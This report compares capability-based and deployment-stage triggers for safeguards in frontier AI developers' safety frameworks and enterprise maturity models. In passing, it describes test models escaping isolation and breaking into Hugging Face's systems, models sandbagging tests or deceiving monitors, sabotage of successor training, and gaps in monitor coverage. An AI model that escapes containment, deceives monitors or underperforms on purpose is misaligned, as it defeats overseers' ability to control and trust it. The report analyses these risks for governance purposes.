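# Do capability-staged AI safety frameworks fall behind when deployment moves faster than assessment?

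## What does it mean to tie a safeguard to capability or to deployment stage?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such documents. Companies that use AI without building it more often follow a maturity model, a set of levels for rating how developed an organisation's practices are.

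A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a misuse filter, an access limit, a monitoring system or a security control. Safeguards are expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Developers therefore don't apply every safeguard to every model from the start. They need a trigger, an event or finding that makes a safeguard obligatory. A capability rule requires a safeguard when a model can do certain things, and a stage rule requires one when the model reaches a certain stage of deployment.

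### One model from training to wide adoption

Halfway through its training, a hypothetical model becomes able to find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks on them. Its developer doesn't know this yet.

Under a capability rule, the developer writes down in advance the level of dangerous ability at which a model will need stronger safeguards, known as a capability threshold. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

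The imaginary model already meets the "if" condition in mid-training, but the rule requires nothing new until someone carries out an assessment, the set of tests, expert judgments and written analysis used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff begin with automated tests and can add slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies, before an internal Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation. Assessment can also continue after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts post-release monitoring and incident investigations among its sources of evidence. If an assessment finds at the end of training that the model has crossed the threshold, the rule requires only that the developer switch on the stronger safeguards. Once they are on, the model can go from fifty testers to fifty million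 users without any new obligation, as long as its measured ability stays the same.

Under a stage rule, the deployment stage triggers the safeguard, so the developer need not know about the hacking ability. The stages are training, testing, internal use, limited release, general release and wide adoption. There can be a gate between stages, which the model may not pass until someone has completed a check. OpenAI described such a rule on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has three stages (research, use by employees, release to outside users), and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. A gate can also fall within training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce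 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

The table follows the imaginary model under both rules. The right-hand column borrows from OpenAI's three-stage scheme.

| Where the model is | What a capability rule requires | What a stage rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing until an assessment | Isolation from the internet, monitoring |
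| Testing | Stronger safeguards, once the assessment finds that the model has crossed the threshold | Continued isolation, then a review before employees use the model in their work |
| Internal use | The same safeguards as before | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can catch misbehaviour, plus misuse filters |
| Limited or general release | The same safeguards as before | A further review, more safety tests, a published account of the results |
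| Wide adoption | The same safeguards as before | Nothing new, unless the rule has a gate for scale |

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it. At OpenAI, a model leaves its isolated environment at this stage and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's three-stage scheme has no separate gate for growth after release. The last stage covers a product whether it has a thousand users or a billion, though OpenAI continues to look for misuse and investigate suspicious accounts.

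Some duties recur on a schedule instead. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a system card, an account of a model's tests and safeguards, with each release. Anthropic explained in the first Risk Report, from February 2026, that system cards focus on what the models can do, while a Risk Report also examines the security controls and deployment safeguards around them.

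### Two senses of "stage"

In business writing about AI, "stage" often means how far an organisation has advanced in adopting the technology, whereas a deployment stage describes an AI model. Maturity models grade an organisation's adoption, placing a company that is running its first pilot below one that has AI in every department, an inventory of its systems and a committee that approves new ones.

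A model's deployment stage and a customer's stage of adoption can change separately. When the accounting firm KPMG and Anthropic announced that Claude would be available to all of KPMG's more than 276,000 employees, KPMG's stage of adoption changed a great deal, but Claude's deployment stage stayed the same because the product had been on general release for years. Conversely, a bank with exemplary AI governance may join the limited release of a new model, but the bank's high maturity level doesn't measure whether that model can write malware.

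The two senses also involve different parties. Frontier safety frameworks bind developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "deployers" for the organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, and a deployer may have no capability tests of its own. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that capability frameworks spell out the developer's duties but hardly address which customers and users may get access to a dangerous capability.

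### What each rule lets through

A developer might make a cheap chatbot by distilling a larger model, which means training a small model to imitate the large one. If the larger model never crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the chatbot, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have jumped. This remains true if a benefits office, a pharmacy chain and a dating app adopt the chatbot and thirty million people come to depend on it, because the rule depends on the chatbot's abilities and not on how widely it is used.

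OpenAI deliberately set this bar high. Its framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, partly because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It deals with political manipulation through other policies, so a model below every threshold may still have protections. But no capability trigger will strengthen the chatbot's protections as more people come to rely on it.

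The opposite case is a powerful agent (an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps) that twelve engineers are piloting on a company network. A stage rule that reserves its main safeguards for general release would not require them for this pilot. Even with only twelve users, though, the agent may be able to cause serious harm if it has passwords to important systems.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reported. A rule that started at public release would never have applied to this model, and neither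 would a capability rule whose safeguards begin at external deployment. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the incident, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The choice between the two designs depends partly on how well capability can be measured. A capability rule spares harmless models and concentrates effort on dangerous ones, but only if tests can tell them apart. A stage rule works even when the tests are wrong, but it treats weak and strong models alike, so a developer must either burden every small product or set requirements too light for the strongest systems. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a quantity that a developer can estimate without testing the model. This saves time, but the size of the training run is only a rough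 stand-in for what the model can do.

Developers mix the two designs. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it externally deploys a model rated "High", and it requires safeguards during development for a model rated "Critical". It uses the capability threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs and the stage to decide when they must be in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has capability thresholds that trigger numbered levels of mitigation, but defines its deployment levels for products that it deploys externally.

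Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds. A usage threshold depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access, as well as on what it can do. One such threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have only moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold unchanged if a company gave it enough access.

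### Three ways a protection can fail to keep up

**Late recognition** occurs when a model crosses an existing threshold but the developer finds out afterwards or remains unsure. Anthropic had this problem when assessing biological weapons risk. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

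The usual remedy is an early warning margin, a gap between the level that prompts preparation and the level the developer considers dangerous. Margins are hard to calibrate. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer". On the policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A developer can also act on suspicion, as Anthropic did in the biological case when it applied the stronger safeguards without a firm finding. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use by its Astra model because the model might be Critical, and it later concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was.

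**Incomplete coverage** means that the developer has a required safeguard, and may know it is needed, but has not switched it on everywhere the model runs. Coverage is the share of those places where the safeguard is on. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, a gap that better capability tests would not have closed.

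Sometimes a change raises the risk but no trigger covers it. One example is the chatbot with thirty million users, and a less obvious one is a customer who gives an existing agent permission to make payments. OpenAI's framework calls for reassessment when deployment conditions change significantly, for instance when the company lets outsiders retrain a model or releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer makes those decisions itself. That clause seems unlikely to cover a permission that a customer grants on its own network, which the developer may never hear about.

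### When a framework has fallen behind

A protection has fallen behind when a model with a dangerous capability is in use, even internally, without the matching safeguard. This exposure period begins when people first use a model that has the capability, whether or not anyone has recognised the capability, and ends when the safeguard is working wherever the model runs. Anthropic made some allowance for such a period in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which said that if it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels.

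A long exposure period does not necessarily mean that harm followed, because people may not have tried to misuse the model, or another safeguard may have stopped them. Harm can also occur when the period is zero, because active safeguards can fail. The measure leaves out harm that needs no dangerous capability, such as poor advice from a weak chatbot to a very large number of people. If wide use or new access makes a modest ability dangerous, the exposure period starts then, even if the model itself has not changed since it passed its tests.

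## What sets off protections under the AI developers' own policies?

*All the labs AI safety plans* compares the 2025 safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that they share the same basic structure. The companies differ on where they set thresholds, when they test, who makes the final decision and what has to happen next. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

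### Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It expected that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

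The policy was partly a way for Anthropic to pressure itself. If a launch could not go ahead without certain safeguards, a growing company would have to find the people and money to build them. By Anthropic's account, this worked for ASL-3. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and in May 2025 it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

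The first policy also required a new assessment every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late and said the extra days had improved its elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. That October it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that the three-month cycle had made staff favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A new assessment was also due whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure multiplies growth in computing power by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

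A three-day delay hardly matters, but the longer interval between tests might. Anthropic had a fair point about test quality, since its review of the policy's first year found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a capable model look weak. But a model can improve a great deal in six months, and a thorough test is of little use if the model acquired a dangerous ability soon after the previous test.

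The October 2024 version also changed the trigger. Anthropic had previously named the tests in advance, but now staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below each threshold, so doubt counted toward triggering protections. Other changes loosened the policy. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that required more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

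The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still contained its central promise. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic pairs each threshold with two sets of measures. One is the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. There are four thresholds:

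- **Known types of chemical or biological weapon.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.
- **New types of chemical or biological weapon.** The model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.
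- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model can replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

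Anthropic writes of a "capability or usage threshold" because the misalignment entry depends largely on what people have let the model do. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly inside AI companies, where a heavily used model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Later it could apply to governments. Anthropic gives no figure for heavy reliance or extensive access, so an outsider would struggle to tell when a system had crossed the threshold. When one does, Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, but it doesn't commit to a fixed list of safeguards.

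The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

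None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic covers those in a separate compliance framework that it wrote to meet its legal duties.

Anthropic's obligations differ by threshold. For known weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and for new ones it will extend them to more kinds of use. Automated research calls for several large projects, including central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems will search for signs of sabotage or theft. These projects may not be ready when they are needed. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold on the basis of models it expects to build. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the target date for the central records.

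Anthropic now assesses risk on a schedule. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models it has already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

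The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be some time after its staff begin using the model. The rule doesn't stop them from using it in the meantime. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable, but by then the model has been in use for weeks or months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, which goes somewhat further than the rule requires.

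Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for an outside review at other times.

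### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company has been rewriting it since August 2026, but still used the 2025 levels to rate its Astra model that September.

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can describe a plausible route to severe harm and can measure the ability involved. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the measurement requirement, some of the abilities that could make tests or safeguards unreliable, such as deliberately doing badly on a test or deceiving monitoring systems, are on a second list of areas that need more research. These abilities have no High or Critical level of their own, though OpenAI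 does plan responses to them, such as assuming the worst about a model that may be hiding its abilities.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can run a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems that society depends on, without human help. For self-improvement, a High model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it outperformed human research scientists. It would also do so if the model produced a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months, which nobody could confirm until those months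 had passed.

OpenAI ties its main safeguards for High capability models to external release. The safeguards for Critical models depend only on capability, so they apply during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

There are exceptions. Every model rated High needs security controls against theft during development. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, since a model that can defeat OpenAI's monitoring could hide other dangers. A model rated High in self-improvement alone needs only the security controls.

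The requirement is stricter at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contained no such specification, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it while OpenAI was still working on the update. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, accompanied the model's broad release with stronger protections.

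OpenAI tests each frontier model before releasing it. It also tests agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including those that only its employees use. It tests a model at a chosen point during training only if it forecasts that the model might pose a severe risk before release. But it promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

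OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So, as at Anthropic, the chief executive or someone they have chosen decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The strength of OpenAI's commitment under its framework depends on what counts as enough protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same version, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that the framework sets no level of assurance that safeguards must reach, so it commits OpenAI to little. The objection seems right. The framework lists safeguards and ways to test them, such as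 measuring how often a monitor catches a model that testers have trained to misbehave. It also tells staff to set a target for each safeguard they choose, but it doesn't say how high the target should be, so a fairly weak safeguard could meet the requirement.

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. When it was published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the newer framework, OpenAI sorts harmful manipulation into risk tiers, although it had stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

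### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the point at which a model without added protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to misaligned models.

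Google DeepMind tries to act before a model reaches one of these critical levels by running "early warning evaluations" at intervals, each with an alert threshold below the critical level. It aims to set the threshold so that the alert goes off if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When an alert goes off, the company draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve it before release. For the AI research levels, the company also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use.

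An alert threshold is set below the critical level to give early warning, but staff have to guess how much a model will improve between tests. Suppose they expect a model to gain ten points on a test before the next round, so they set the alert ten points below the critical level. If the model gains twenty, it can pass both levels in the same interval. Testing more often would reduce this risk, but it would also bring back the rushed tests that led Anthropic to lengthen its testing interval.

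The table compares the three policies.

| Policy | Trigger | Checkpoint | Internal use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help with weapons or automate research; for sabotage, also reliance and access | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a much more capable model goes public | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | Planned safeguards and a public account of the remaining risk; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
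| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Tests before release; tests during training if forecasts justify them | Security controls at High; extra safeguards for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity; full safeguards at Critical | At High, no release without adequate safeguards; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
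| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability level, with an earlier alert | Early warning evaluations at intervals | Safety case before large-scale use at the AI research levels | Response plan after an alert; approved safety case before release |

### What the companies promise if a rival is less careful

A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies deal with this in quite different ways.

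OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Safeguards stronger than the other developer's are easy to maintain if that developer has almost none, so the main limit is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

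Anthropic, by contrast, promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model past the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. As long as it believes it has a significant lead, it will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but doesn't promise to delay.

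Anthropic's current promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases its promises don't cover, but it isn't obliged to. The original promise would have mattered most in that kind of race, because stopping would have hurt the company a great deal.

### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what AI developers do collectively. If one company pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the world still gets dangerous models, from the developers with the weakest protections. The company that paused also falls behind, and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems or influence how others behave. A company's promise to keep its own risk low whatever others do could therefore make the world less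 safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the old requirements. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged the standard currently impossible to meet and thought that meeting it would probably take help from the national security community. Such help did not seem close. Federal action on AI safety had been slow, and Anthropic's own tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that the danger had arrived. Anthropic could have made the higher safety levels easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

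GovAI accepts much of this reasoning. On balance, it prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it won't follow in practice. It values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports because they make Anthropic more open, though both still depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how those companies react.

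Critics object that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it still applies when stopping becomes hard. If a company can withdraw it shortly before that point, outsiders have less reason to believe its next promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which gives some support to the idea that people relied on what it said about safety. He doesn't name the promise to stop, but it was among the best-known parts of the company's safety policy.

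Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it changed the text openly, before any model had reached the higher levels. This answers a charge of deception well, but it doesn't help much with the complaint about reliance, since people who had planned around the promise lost it either way. The collective action argument also doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the promise in February 2026, because it could have kept the promise and added an exception for a careless rival, as OpenAI did. But if Anthropic expected to have careless rivals most of the time, the promise might rarely have applied with such an exception.

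It is also unclear whether public goals push a company as hard as binding requirements do. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will have the same effect on its staff as the old safety levels did. The record so far is mixed. By October 2026, the company had finished one goal more than two months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outside experts who competed for rewards. Across 24 combinations of question and classifier, the system matched the best human attempt once and beat it 23 times.

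Anthropic delayed or dropped other goals. It moved the first deadline for an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on more basic security improvements. It also retired a goal on making sure that Claude follows its constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. One part of that goal, a check of training data, had found nothing that existing reviews missed, but Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. The company published its reasons for each change. But missing a Roadmap goal doesn't oblige it to hold back a model, whereas missing an ASL standard once did.

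In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei still thinks pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now argues that companies need to slow down.

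This six-week delay supports Anthropic's claim that it would act without a rule forcing it to. But it also suggests that a leading company can wait at least a few weeks without letting its least careful rivals take the lead, which makes the old promise look less unrealistic. The delay is too short, though, to show much about the effects of a year-long pause.

Anthropic wants to stay at the front of the field so that other companies copy its safety practices. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a leading company also draws others into a race to build more powerful AI, and that even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

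Amodei proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give independent evaluators access inside AI companies. The law would also set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and control the overall pace of the most advanced development. Unlike one company's promise to stop, it would also apply to that company's American competitors.

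## What sets off protections under enterprise maturity models?

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a bank that buys an AI assistant didn't train the model and may not know which model the assistant runs on. It is also more likely to worry about a leaked customer file than about a biological weapon. If it wants to know whether its controls are good enough, it may well turn to a maturity model.

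Most maturity models contain no trigger for protections. They grade the organisation, and a low grade doesn't stop it from using a powerful system. Some newer guidance for agents links controls to a system's autonomy and access, but none of the documents compared here ties any protection to the AI model's measured capability.

### From software contractors to AI

In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a way for the US government to judge the companies that wrote its software, and it published a questionnaire the next year. This grew into the five-level model in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993). *Carnegie Mellon's capability maturity model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2007) describes a Level 1 company's work as ad hoc and occasionally chaotic, with success depending on individual effort. By Level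 3 the company has a standard written process, and at Level 5 it uses measurements of its own work to keep improving.

The government couldn't inspect software that nobody had written yet, so it assessed the contractor's working practices. This was sensible because a contractor controls what it makes. A company that buys AI has much less control over the model, so its good practices are weaker evidence of what the model will do.

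In a maturity model, "capability" means what an organisation can do reliably, whereas in a frontier safety framework it means what an AI model can do. For example, the US General Services Administration (GSA) publishes an "AI Capability Maturity Model" for federal agencies. According to GSA's *AI Capability Maturity*, it is meant to mark milestones in an agency's progress and help the agency plan investments. An agency could score well on it while using only a simple program that sorts letters.

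### One model, level by level

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, explains in detail what its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) measures, which makes the model a useful example. It grades a company's whole security programme rather than individual AI projects, for which the Alliance has a separate catalogue of controls and a questionnaire.

The model has twelve categories, including governance, identity management, data security, supplier assessment and incident response. A company can be at a different level in each:

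- **Level 1, Initial.** The company has no security practices specific to AI, so there is nothing to measure.
- **Level 2, Repeatable.** Staff do the basic work consistently, though partly by hand. One sign of this level is that they reconcile three sources of information manually.
- **Level 3, Defined.** Standard practices have replaced improvised ones. A small company with low-risk uses of AI might reasonably stop here.
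- **Level 4, Capable.** The company has stronger practices than average, which not every company needs. The Alliance suggests Level 3 to Level 4 in most categories as a target for many large companies.
- **Level 5, Efficient.** The programme is fully automated and keeps improving itself. The Alliance thinks very few companies should aim for this in every category, because the last step is steep and expensive.

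A company can start by scoring itself in about 30 minutes. It then checks one to three indicators for each level from Level 2 upwards. The evidence includes logs, system settings, training records and written decisions, and software can check some indicators automatically. The Alliance recommends repeating the exercise every year and, for larger or riskier programmes, checking the most urgent gaps every quarter. A company may substitute its own indicators if they represent the same level of maturity.

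These indicators are fairly new. According to Mogull's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026), the Alliance received more than 600 comments on the model's overall structure but published the indicators before the public had reviewed them.

No level forbids a company from using AI. A company at Level 1 in every category can give an agent access to its payment system without breaking any rule in the model. The Alliance calls the model "a set of guidelines, not a mandate". Some Level 4 practices assume that the company has already reached Level 3 elsewhere, but the Alliance says even these dependencies are not strict requirements.

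The governance category includes a safety and ethics review for high-risk uses, and a company could still choose not to launch anything that hasn't passed it. But the company would decide which uses count as high-risk and what happens when someone skips the review.

Model security is the category closest to a capability rule. It covers choosing and approving models, keeping a register of them, monitoring their behaviour, and "version pinning", which means keeping an application on one version of a model until the company decides to change it. With these practices, a company can know which model it is running, but not necessarily what that model can do.

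### Who decides the score?

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) grades organisations on five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for agents, which McKinsey added this year. Its four levels range from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. The scores are based on a survey of people who worked on AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. Their answers are useful for comparing industries, but they would be weak grounds for approving a particular agent.

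MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, helped develop the original software model. Its AI maturity model has five levels: initial, adopted, defined, managed and optimized (MITRE, 2024). *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which an assessment team answers a set of questions, plans improvements and later repeats the exercise. The process is meant to help an organisation adopt AI successfully, so a good score partly reflects how well the organisation has worked AI into its operations. The score and the risk could therefore rise together.

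Companies that sell AI products publish maturity models too. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) describes 24 dimensions with five levels each, from "Latent" to "Leading". It draws on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners. These are decent evidence of how responsible AI work develops inside companies, but they don't show that a company at Level 4 has fewer accidents than one at Level 2.

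*The Six Levels of AI Maturity* (Sanders, 2026) describes the maturity model of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. At the fourth level, a company has moved from spreadsheets to "a unified control plane", which is roughly the kind of product Credo AI sells. Sanders estimates that companies need two to three months to reach Level 2 and four to six months to reach Level 3. By contrast, Mogull writes that AI suppliers seem to release new versions and features almost weekly. Sanders's descriptions of the levels include no test of the underlying AI model and no point at which a company must hold a system back.

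The same grade can also rest on different amounts of checking. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit, has an AI Maturity Assessment with three levels. Organisations can complete it with a light questionnaire or a detailed audit of the evidence, according to the security company Tripwire. Saleme objects in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that maturity models don't record who validated the claimed level. This matters most when a customer or regulator relies on the grade, since a company that assesses itself only for planning has little reason to inflate its grade.

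### Controls that depend on autonomy and access

OWASP came closer to a real trigger in June 2026, when it published a second maturity model in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. A company places each agent in one of six tiers and then checks whether its governance is strong enough for that tier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists the tiers:

- **AT0:** tools that employees use without approval
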